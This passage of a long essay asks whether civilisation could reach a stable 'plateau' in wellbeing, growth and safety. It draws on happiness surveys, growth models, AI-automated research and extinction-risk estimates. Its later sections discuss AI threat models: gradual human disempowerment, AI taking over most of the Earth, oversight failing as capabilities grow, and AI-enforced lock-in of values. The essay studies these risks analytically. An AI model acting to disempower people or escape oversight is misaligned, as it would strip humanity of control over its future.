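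People's use of the scale may also change as their lives improve. Suppose people rate their lives at 6 in one decade and 6 again in the next, but in the second decade rate their earlier lives at 5. Either they remember the past as worse than it was, or a 6 now stands for a better life than it used to. Prati and Senik (2025), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, used old American surveys that asked people about both their present and past lives. After correcting for this rescaling, they found that American wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, roughly in line with income and health. Their correction relies on people's memories, and people may like to believe that their lives have improved. Still, the possibility of rescaling makes flat survey answers weaker evidence of flat welfare than they appear.

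### Absolute and relative needs

If the paradox is real, Keynes's distinction between absolute and relative needs could explain it. Once people have met their absolute needs, a raise may help them mainly by putting them ahead of others, so giving everyone the same raise would do little. People also get used to new possessions, so the pleasure of owning them fades, but they keep comparing themselves with their neighbours.

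In *Income and Well-Being*, a study of incomes across counties, people with higher household incomes reported more happiness, more life satisfaction and less negative emotion, but living in a richer county was associated only with less negative emotion. This fits fairly well with the idea that happiness depends on how people's incomes compare with their neighbours'. A general rise in income can relieve hunger and cold, which hurt regardless of what the neighbours have, but its effect on happiness may largely cancel out because the neighbours get richer too. However, people also compare themselves with others outside their county, and a county's average income is only a rough measure of absolute income.

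*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with incomes close to zero* (Galbraith et al., 2024) is perhaps the best evidence that people can be content with little. It surveyed 2,966 people in Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites around the world. Most of the communities had monetary incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, much the same as Gallup's American average of 6.76 on a slightly different question, and four sites averaged above 8.

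Monetary income understates what people have if they grow their own food and build their own houses, and the same question may mean different things in different languages. The study also doesn't show that people in rich countries would be equally satisfied after losing most of their income. Plant cites evidence that life satisfaction falls in recessions. Easterlin attributes this to the mortgages and other commitments people take on when they expect to get richer. But the study shows that a community can report a good life with far less wealth than a rich country has, which makes an early plateau seem less bleak.

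However, Keynes's two classes of needs do not correspond neatly to poor and rich societies. A cure for childhood leukaemia is worth as much to a family if every other family can have it too, so it meets an absolute need by Keynes's definition, yet nobody could have bought one in 1930 at any price. Inventions keep making it possible to meet absolute needs that people could not meet before, and a society that stopped once it had met the familiar ones would not know which others it was leaving unmet.

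### What present-day answers leave out

The same problem affects all the survey evidence. The richest and poorest people in an American survey could both take antibiotics, while the richest person in 1800 could not. Comparing people within such a survey shows what money buys when technology is fixed, but not what new technology would add.

Surveys also include only living people, so average reported satisfaction can be the same in a community that loses many of its children as in one that loses hardly any. On the figures Crafts cites, British boys in 2011 could expect to live about 35% longer than in 1931. If each year of life had been equally satisfying in both periods, the average life would have contained about 35% more satisfaction, but the survey average would not have changed. Future technology might extend lives much further, and no study of people with ordinary lifespans can show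 how much that would be worth to them.

The scales also have a highest answer. Starting from 6.76 and rising by a third of a point per doubling, the average American would reach the top of the ladder after about ten doublings. At 2% growth, that would take roughly 350 years. Any later improvement would not show up in the results, because people could not answer more than 10.

Existing brains may also limit how good life can feel. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as high as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell saying that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. They suspect he was exaggerating, but think other kinds of mind might have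 experiences well beyond any that people have now. This is speculation, though it is hard to see why human brains would already be near the limit.

Present data could be misleading about whether wellbeing levels off as wealth grows. For example, it may level off among the least happy people. But if extra income does little for people with severe depression, that is probably because no reliable cure is available to buy. This would be a reason to do more research, and wouldn't suggest that these people have enough.

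MacAskill thinks medieval peasants would probably regard today's rich countries as Cockaigne, their mythical land of plenty where food was unlimited and everyone stayed young. Yet people who live in these countries can list many things that are still wrong. People who reach a plateau that looks ideal to us might likewise see much left to improve.

### How much of what was possible?

*No Easy Eutopia* goes further and argues that a future could seem wonderful to everyone living in it and still miss out on most of the value it could have had. Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to compare the value of different futures. A great future is more than twice as good as a comfortable one if a 50-50 gamble between the great future and extinction would be better than a guarantee of the comfortable one. Most people would not accept that gamble on behalf of humanity, so the paper's conclusion needs a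 strong argument.

The value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five, each independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor then averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03, and only about one future in a thousand scores above 0.48.

A plateau that did well in every respect would score quite well overall. If it scored 0.8 on all five factors, the product would be 0.33, about two-thirds of that one-in-a-thousand future. A plateau with 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth would score only 0.03. Averaging the factors would give this second plateau 0.73, so the conclusion depends heavily on multiplying them. Multiplying is clearly right for some pairs, such as the number of people and how well each lives. It is less obviously right for happiness and freedom, because a happy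 life without much freedom still seems to be worth something.

The worry about a single serious flaw doesn't depend on the exact formula. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. A society that reached a plateau while keeping factory farming could still score very well on wellbeing surveys, because they cover only people. People could also disagree about what makes a life good. Today, almost anything that makes people happier also helps them get what they want and tends to bring friendship and knowledge. A more advanced society could produce any one of these without the others, and might choose the wrong one.

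The other argument is about scale. On a linear view, such as classical utilitarianism, a well-used parcel of resources adds just as much value however many others there are. People could affect at most about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society filling only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Using the resources for ordinary good lives might also fall far short, if the best use of the same matter and energy is much better than a typical use.

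This can be true even if welfare per person has a ceiling, because the formula u = b − 1/c limits how good a year of one life can be but not how many people can live. Suppose that a life with consumption of 1 is only just worth living, and that everyone now has 100. With γ = 2, doubling everyone's consumption adds 0.005 to each person's welfare, while doubling the population at the same standard of living adds 0.99 for each person already there, almost 200 times as much. With logarithmic utility, the new people add about seven times as much as the extra consumption.

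A comfortable plateau would lose little on a person-affecting view or a view that values only average welfare, since neither view gives much reason to regret leaving galaxies unsettled. Someone who thinks there is a fairly low limit to how much good humanity can do might also be content, because billions of happy, free people living in peace could already be close to that limit.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this last view works only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes, not to the value of the whole universe. If the universe is vast and full of other civilisations, humanity's contribution moves its total value only a tiny way along the curve. A tiny stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight, so a view that limits the total value is in practice close to a linear one.

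How such a view combines good and bad also matters. Suppose good and bad have separate limits of equal size, and one star system of happy people gets more than halfway to the limit for good. Then one star system of suffering gets more than halfway to the limit for bad, and a civilisation spread over 10²² stars would lose most of its value because of misery around one of them. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this, and a wide range of futures can then count as nearly ideal. But oddly, a future in which millions of galaxies of suffering were exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere would be no better than extinction, and adding one happy star system would make that future nearly ideal.

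These are real difficulties, but views on which value has no limit also face a serious one. On such views, a tiny chance of a near-best future, with extinction as the alternative, can be better than a guaranteed comfortable future. Moorhouse and MacAskill also set aside moral views that do not put all possible futures on a single scale. Someone with such a view could prefer the comfortable plateau without saying what fraction of the best future's value it achieves.

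People who are unsure which view is right must weigh the views against each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally likely views. Two of them value a comfortable future at 0.8 of the best feasible one, and the third, on which value has no limit, puts it at 0.0001. The average is about 0.53, so a guaranteed comfortable future would be better than an even chance of the best one or extinction. But this calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. If the gap is much larger on the view without a limit, that view dominates the average, and the comfortable future is worth only a small fraction of the best.

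## What advanced AI would change about reaching a plateau and living on one

The world could drift onto a comfortable plateau without anyone deciding to stop, because progress needs inventors and they may become scarce. Advanced AI could supply as many researchers as there are computers to run them. That would make an accidental early plateau much less likely and might bring a late one forward by centuries or more. Advanced AI could also leave most people without economic power, and let whoever held power keep it for a very long time.

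### Running out of inventors

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that the regular doubling of computer chip density had come to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity was halving about every 13 years, so steady progress required doubling the research effort in that time.

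Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use a standard equation for this, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

growth rate of technology ∝ (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β

λ measures how much extra researchers speed up discovery, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. In Bloom's data, λ ÷ β is about one third, so in the long run technology grows a third as fast as research effort. For technology to grow 2% a year, research effort must grow 6% a year.

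*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) considers what happens if the population shrinks instead. Fertility in rich countries is already below replacement, so world population may eventually decline rather than stabilise. In standard growth models, living standards then stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero.

The equation gives a rough estimate of that plateau's height. Suppose incomes now grow by 2% a year, and the number of people, researchers included, falls by 1% a year. If ideas got no harder to find, incomes would level off at 7.4 times today's. With λ = 1 and β = 3, they would level off at only 1.9 times today's, with three-quarters of the gain coming in the first century.

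This would be an early plateau that nobody chose, and it would not last. A population of 8 billion that fell by 1% a year would shrink to about 350,000 after 1,000 years and 15 people after 2,000. Jones finds that a society can get trapped even if it adopts the best policy, if it does so too late.

Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, expects progress to slow considerably but continue as long as there are people. Researchers are getting older, they need longer to learn what others already know, and they increasingly have to work in large teams. People also want more improvements in services, where productivity is hard to raise. Kenny's main remedy is to give far more of the world's people a chance to innovate. He sees no reason to panic, since ten billion people living sustainably with slowly improving technology would have seemed utopian to their ancestors.

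A century of slow growth seems much more likely than a permanent decline, because nobody can forecast birth rates for a thousand years. But in these models, if civilisation plateaus without choosing to, the level it reaches depends almost entirely on how many people do research, and AI could change that.

### When machines do the research

The supply of AI researchers would not depend on birth rates. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months, and five more years at that pace would make it enough for about 640 million virtual researchers.

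Whether progress then accelerates or fades depends on λ and β. If technology doubles, the economy can afford about twice as many research machines, which multiplies the speed of discovery by 2^λ. But the next ideas are harder to find, which divides that speed by 2^β. If λ is larger, each advance brings the next one sooner and growth accelerates, but if β is larger, progress slows down again.

With Bloom's ratio of one third, growth slows down. Automating only research would therefore raise the plateau but not remove it. If population still shrank by 1% a year, incomes would top out at 2.2 times today's level instead of 1.9. Even if the new researchers first pushed growth to 20% a year, incomes would top out at only about 6.4 times today's level.

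But the ratio differs a lot between fields. Trammell and Korinek put it at about 5 for semiconductors, ignoring any help from discoveries in other industries, and above 1 for the efficiency of AI software. Progress in these two fields determines how many virtual researchers a given budget can run, so AI research could accelerate even if most other research did not. Faster AI research could also lead sooner to machines that can do all the other work.

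Automating production would matter even more. If machines can do every job, including building more machines, the economy can grow without more people. Natural resources would still hold it back somewhat, and Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which they keep earning a constant share of output:

growth of output = growth of technology ÷ share of output that goes to natural resources

Machines and buildings now earn a third of output, so technology that improves by 1% a year supports growth of about 1.5% a year. If they earned 95%, the same improvement would support growth of 20% a year.

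Such growth would run into physical limits quickly. People now use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. If energy use also grew by 20% a year, it would match that sunlight in about 47 years. Full automation could therefore bring a plateau within a lifetime, unless the economy expanded into space or could grow without using more energy.

### The tasks that machines cannot do

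The main objection to forecasts of this kind is that an economy's output is limited by the tasks it does worst. A builder with unlimited steel but no electricians cannot finish a building. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite.

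If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output would rise by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table applies this to software, to half of all the work people do, and to nearly everything.

| Share of the economy that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
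| One third (cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes the gains small. If people always have to do some of the work, growth eventually falls to the rate at which they get better at it, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Income would then be close to a plateau, several times higher than today's, and even excellent machines could not raise it further.

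It could take a long time to find out whether machines will eventually take over every task. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of AI as a continuation of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and futures in which machines take over every task look the same for about 75 years as those in which they never do. In a second simulation, the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. These numbers are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks industries had automated in the past, a step Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic.

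Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to them, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation would come earlier than they are willing to consider. A more basic reply is that weak links need not be permanent. Trammell and Korinek point out that people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that have all of them can do any job a person can, including jobs nobody has invented yet. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds that even if law or taste reserved large parts of the economy for humans, output could rise massively before it levelled off. It rates explosive growth this century about as likely as not, given nearly complete automation.

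The weak-link argument is persuasive about the next few decades, when machines will clearly be much better at some tasks than others. It is much less persuasive about the next thousand years, unless the last weak links are tasks people want other people to do.

### Where automated research stands in late 2026

AI companies report large gains from using AI in their own research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect many of the figures:

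- Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, according to the company's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview.
- Its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared decisions about AI research in April 2026, Mythos Preview's were better than the human researchers' 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's models of 2025.
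- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending and lines of code measure how much the companies use AI, which may be very different from how much they discover with it. People also judge their own productivity poorly, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

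Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to reach a given level of ability, has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. For AI progress to keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power, a tripling of efficiency would have to produce AI good enough to triple research effort.

A tripling adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. For the feedback to sustain itself, each point therefore has to add about 15% to research effort. The reported fourfold gain came while Anthropic's models improved by 16 points, or 9% per point. The feedback is real, but on this estimate it isn't yet strong enough.

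The margin is thin. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, and a return of 9% per point would exceed it. But technical workers in another survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points is about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. The return per point has also been rising, so a calculation based on the last two years may understate the return over the next two.

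Even if AI passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. AI might greatly improve one part of the training process while another part limited overall progress. Some parts also have little room to improve, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. Or AI might become very good at AI research, where it can check its results quickly, without getting much better at the messier work that determines living standards. Two of the co-authors, writing for the testing organisation METR (2026), say the evidence for such bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

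Ord thinks it plausible that AI self-improvement will set off an intelligence explosion, but he doubts it will. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he suggests that a superintelligent system trained in a data centre might be like a brilliant new graduate, able to learn any job but without the experience that senior jobs require. He thinks gaining that experience could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Although such delays matter a great deal to people alive now, they make little difference to when a late plateau arrives, because even several decades are short compared with the thousands of years that unaided research might need.

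### Running a plateau with AI

A society on a plateau still has to replace what wears out. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines and buildings lose 5% of their value a year and are initially worth two and a half years' output. Replacing that lost value would then take an eighth of each year's output. If AI did this work, a small or shrinking population could maintain living standards that would otherwise need millions of engineers.

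People who rely on AI risk forgetting how to do the work themselves. Ord notes that a researcher who gives AI a four-hour task misses what they would have learned by doing it. After several generations, perhaps nobody could repair the power grid if the AI failed, and a plateau that looked very secure would depend on a single technology.

AI could also watch for asteroids, unusual outbreaks and attempts to build weapons, without its monitoring becoming lax after a century with no incidents. But the same abilities help attackers. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the dangers. Raising output requires improving nearly every link in production, but an attacker can do great harm by breaking just one, for example by hacking a virology laboratory.

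Agreements between countries might become easier to enforce. Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to photograph. Chips could report their location, and an AI inspector might be able to search a rival's laboratories and report only violations. A government might accept that more readily than human inspectors, who remember what they see. Both sides would still have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the AI inspector.

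### Who would own the output?

If machines can do nearly all work, most income goes to the people who own them. Trammell and Korinek find that labour's share of income falls towards zero in almost every model of full automation. Total wages could rise or fall, because they equal labour's share multiplied by output. If output grows a hundredfold while labour's share falls from two-thirds to 1%, total wages rise by half. If the share falls to 0.3% instead, they fall by more than half.

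Average living standards could therefore be very high while people who own nothing are poorer than they are today. Preventing this would take only a small share of output. If output were a hundred times today's and the population were the same, dividing a tenth of it equally would give everyone ten times today's average income. But those in control may have no reason to share it.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures might stop serving people's interests even if no AI system tries to seize power. They serve those interests now partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and cultures need people to create and spread ideas. If AI can do all these things better and more cheaply, competition pushes every institution to rely on it, and people lose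 much of their influence.

Each loss makes the others harder to prevent. Companies that need few workers can spend their wealth lobbying for laws that suit them. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, as is often true of governments funded by oil. AI-made media could then persuade people that all this is normal. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence, and might end up unable to secure even what they need to live.

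One reply is that people would keep their votes and property, and could use AI themselves. An assistant loyal to its user would warn them of what was happening and help them organise against it. This is a good answer if the problem is ignorance, but a weaker one if the problem is competition, because a country that accepted being less efficient to keep people in charge might lose out to one that did not, however well AI advised its citizens.

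Another reply is that societies do not always follow their incentives. Ord thinks an economist looking at nineteenth-century Britain might have seen no reason for men to share the vote with women, yet men did share it, partly because they came to think it was right. Rich countries also support many people who will never work again. But these changes happened while economies and armies depended on ordinary people, so we can't tell from history how much they were due to conscience.

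A plateau might reduce the danger of people losing control to AI. Much of the pressure to hand decisions to AI comes from rivals who are growing faster, and that pressure would weaken once nobody could gain much by growing. But people would have to stay in control until then, because a plateau could make an earlier loss of control permanent.

### How AI could make institutions last

No government has lasted forever, in large part because rulers die, their successors have other ideas, and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, could remove all three obstacles. The result would be lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or shares of power stay fixed for a very long time.

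They argue first that a digital mind could store a detailed understanding of what an institution's founders wanted, whereas a written constitution leaves a great deal open to interpretation. Computers can copy such a mind exactly, and keeping several copies would make lasting errors rare. Suppose an institution keeps eleven copies of a file, each digit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted in any year, and a yearly check restores whatever most copies agree on. If faults are independent, a file of a million billion digits has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of containing any error after a million years.

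The institution then needs officials who act on those values. AI officials would not age, and the institution could regularly replace them with fresh copies of the originals to keep their goals from drifting. If something unforeseen happened, the institution could run a stored copy of an original mind and ask what it would have decided. Many copies could check one another's work, and an army of loyal machines would have no reason to join a rebellion.

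Finally, there must be nobody outside strong enough to interfere. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could survive for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The main remaining threat might be an alien civilisation.

All of this requires people to know how to give AI lasting goals, which they cannot yet do reliably. The argument also shows only that lock-in would be feasible, not that anyone will attempt it. Still, it weakens one of the strongest reasons to think no halt could be permanent. If a ban had a 1% risk of collapsing in each 25-year generation, it would almost certainly end within 10,000 years. If AI enforcement cut that risk to one in a million, the ban would have a 96% chance of lasting a million years.

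None of these steps depends on what the values are. The same copies, checks and loyal machines could enforce a ban on engineered plagues or the wishes of a dictator. They could also preserve an honest mistake. If the founders of an otherwise good plateau had kept factory farming, their institution would keep it too.

A society could try to lock in only a few protections, such as a ban on seizing power by force, and leave everything else open to change. This seems much safer than fixing a complete set of values, but someone has to decide which rules are permanent, and every exception to them weakens the protection.

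A higher annual risk of catastrophe makes it more tempting to lock in a plateau before anyone knows what it should be like. Suppose that lock-in removes all such risk, and a society considers waiting 1,000 years to learn more about what is good. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the society has only a 37% chance of surviving the wait, so the plateau it eventually chooses would have to be 2.7 times as good as the one it could have now to justify waiting. If the risk is one in a million a year, an improvement of 0.1% is enough.

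### What people would do

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that all this has gone well. In its "solved world", technology is mature, society is just and peaceful, and machines do every necessary task. Bostrom asks whether human lives could still be good if nobody needed anyone to do anything.

Losing paid work is the smaller part of the problem, because people could fill their time with hobbies, children and learning. But a drug might keep them fitter than exercise does, technology might put knowledge directly into their brains, and a robot might be better at looking after their children. Many activities would then lose the reason people now have for doing them, which Bostrom calls deep redundancy.

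He doesn't think it would make life worthless. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, a benefit he thinks critics dismiss too quickly, and could have richer experiences of art, nature or understanding. They could also do things for their own sake and set themselves goals, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. The feeling of boredom would be easy to remove, though activities could be uninteresting even if nobody minded.

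Some purposes might remain because they depend on other people. If a friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, no machine can write it for you. The same is true of keeping a promise or carrying on a family tradition. Trammell and Korinek give similar examples of work for which people might stay in demand, such as childcare, sport and religious services. These tasks are also the most likely permanent weak links, so the work that keeps an economy from growing further could also give people something to do.

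There is little evidence about whether this would be enough. Retired people live without being economically necessary, and many enjoy it, but they spent decades being needed, and most still have families who depend on them in some way. Bostrom's redesigned minds may have nothing in common with retired people. His arguments make it doubtful that a late plateau would have to be dull, but they depend on people being able to choose how they live.

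### Four ways of surviving AI

Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead and divide the futures in which humanity survives AI into four kinds. In a "technical plateau", AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard. In a "cultural plateau", it never does because humanity bans the necessary research. In the other two, AI becomes extremely powerful, but either its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity ("alignment") or people can reliably detect and disable any system that would ("oversight").

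They treat these as four layers of protection, of which only one has to work. The probability of disaster is therefore the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of disaster is about 6%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is about 66%. Their standard for survival is fairly low. It includes worlds governed by AI, as long as people can still make meaningful choices about their own lives, so some of the futures that worry Kulveit and colleagues would count.

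A technical plateau would affect only AI, so other technology could keep improving. But that progress would still depend largely on human inventors, so a shrinking population could still bring on Jones's early plateau. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the science needed to improve AI will remain too hard. Shortages of data or limits to current methods might hold AI back for decades, but they're much weaker reasons to expect it to stall for thousands of years. AI also wouldn't have to surpass people to be dangerous, since millions of systems with roughly human abilities could be enough if they controlled weapons and large parts of the economy.

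A cultural plateau leaves people free to invent other things, so living standards could keep rising. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one likely route to a ban. Small accidents are common but change few minds. An accident large enough to convince everybody is less likely and might kill a great many people. The Hindenburg disaster helped to end airship travel and Three Mile Island held back nuclear power, but no accident's influence on technology has lasted a thousand years. Elites might also ban AI to protect their own position, and such a ban would preserve that position as well as safety. Any ban would also have to last without AGI, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect to make permanent institutions possible.

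Alignment leaves the widest range of plateaus open. It could lead to Bostrom's solved world, but survival requires only that AI has no reason to kill people. AI might take over most of the Earth and leave people something like a wildlife refuge, which could be comfortable and last a very long time. This might not be stable, though, because if one set of powerful systems ignored humanity, companies would try to build others that were more useful.

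Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous AI exists, and Cappelen and colleagues think constant progress makes this especially hard. Dangers may at times grow faster than the means of controlling them, and each success encourages researchers to build something more powerful. On a late plateau, both pressures would ease because AI would have stopped improving. People would have to control the most powerful systems anyone could ever build, but they could spend centuries learning how those systems fail.

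## Could a civilisation on a plateau stay safe for a very long time?

A civilisation that kept its machines under control would still have to survive natural disasters and the other dangers people create. Its institutions would have to contain those dangers for as long as the plateau lasted.

### What humanity's survival so far shows

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have already lasted to limit how high the natural extinction rate could plausibly be. A high rate would make such a long history very unlikely, so that history is evidence against a high rate. This indirect method helps because the rate can't be measured directly, and adding up the known natural hazards would leave out the unknown ones.

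The genus *Homo*, which includes modern humans and their closest extinct relatives, is about two million years old. If its chance of extinction had been one in 870,000 a year, the upper limit that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, it would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long. A higher rate would make its survival even less likely, so the true rate is probably lower. The table shows how the limit changes with a shorter record or a stricter test.

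| Record of survival | Rate that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modern humans, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Modern humans, 315,000 years (older fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A natural hazard of one in 87,000 a year would leave a plateau about a one-in-100,000 chance of lasting a million years, so the record of modern humans alone can't show that a plateau could survive natural hazards for that long. The longer record is more encouraging, but it covers a whole genus, and most of the species in it died out. After correcting for gaps in the fossils, researchers put the median lifespan of species in the human lineage at about 970,000 years.

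Other evidence also suggests that the natural hazard is low. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years, and mass extinctions happen about once every 30 million. Supervolcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, but people survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago. People are now far more numerous and widespread.

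One objection is that only survivors can look back on a record of survival. If a species needed 200,000 years to produce scientists, all scientists would belong to species that had survived at least that long, even if most species like theirs died out much sooner.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by adding to their model the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. In one version, this happens by chance at a constant rate. The limit on the extinction rate then weakens by less than a factor of two, even if this step would normally take billions of years. This is because the few species that produced scientists despite a high extinction rate would have done so unusually early. If species typically lasted 1,000 years, those scientists would usually find about 1,000 years of history.

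They also try versions in which the chance rises over time, several steps must happen in order, or the process takes a fixed time. The objection succeeds only if science was very unlikely to appear much earlier than it did. They find this implausible, because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Art and tools are only indirect evidence about science, but the data on asteroids and on other mammals are much less vulnerable to the objection.

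### Estimates of the risk people create

A long record of survival can rule out a high risk only from hazards that have stayed the same or declined. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, which is far too short a time to infer much about their risk. As a rough comparison, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was still at least one in 3,000, about 290 times the upper limit of one in 870,000 for the yearly risk from natural causes.

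Most other estimates of human-made risk are expert judgements. In 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the following century.

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, collected forecasts from specialists and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events over short periods. According to the organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%.

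The research group AI Impacts conducted the latest large survey, which covers only AI, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the researchers surveyed gave a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median in 2023 was 5%. Only about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

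One of those insiders, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, gives a much more alarming figure of over 10% for the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

The table converts the estimates that have a time limit into a constant risk per year.

| Estimate | Method and date | Risk | Equivalent risk per year |
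| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural extinction | Upper limit from two million years of survival, 2019 | | Below 1 in 870,000 |
| Superforecasters | Tournament median, 2022 | 1% by 2100 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Specialists | Tournament median, 2022 | 6% by 2100 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Ord | Personal judgement, 2020 | One in six over a century | 1 in 550 |
| Conference participants | Informal survey, 2008 | 19% by 2100 | 1 in 440 |
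| Hubinger (AI only) | Personal judgement, 2026 | Over 10% in a decade | More than 1 in 95 |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Ord includes catastrophes that people survive and Hubinger counts only AI. Some surveys define catastrophe much more loosely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts in late 2025 judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. That could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

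Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and the specialists and superforecasters disagreed by a factor of six. Even so, the lowest estimate in the table is more than 100 times the natural limit. If that level of risk were permanent, a civilisation would have about a 28% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million.

The forecasters' risk estimates might not apply permanently. The forecasters were considering decades in which people will probably invent powerful new technologies, so their estimates combine transition risk, which would end on a plateau, with state risk, which would continue. Nobody has asked them to estimate the two separately.

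### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that many civilisations suddenly acquire the power to destroy themselves. Some limit what people may do and survive what he called the "time of perils", while others die. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly suggested in *On What Matters* (2011) that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. Ord, who calls this period the Precipice, also hopes it can be short.

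Their hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* how much depends on it. He starts with a model in which every century has the same value and the same risk, r. This describes a plateau with a constant hazard. Counting only the centuries that humanity gets through, the expected length of the future is

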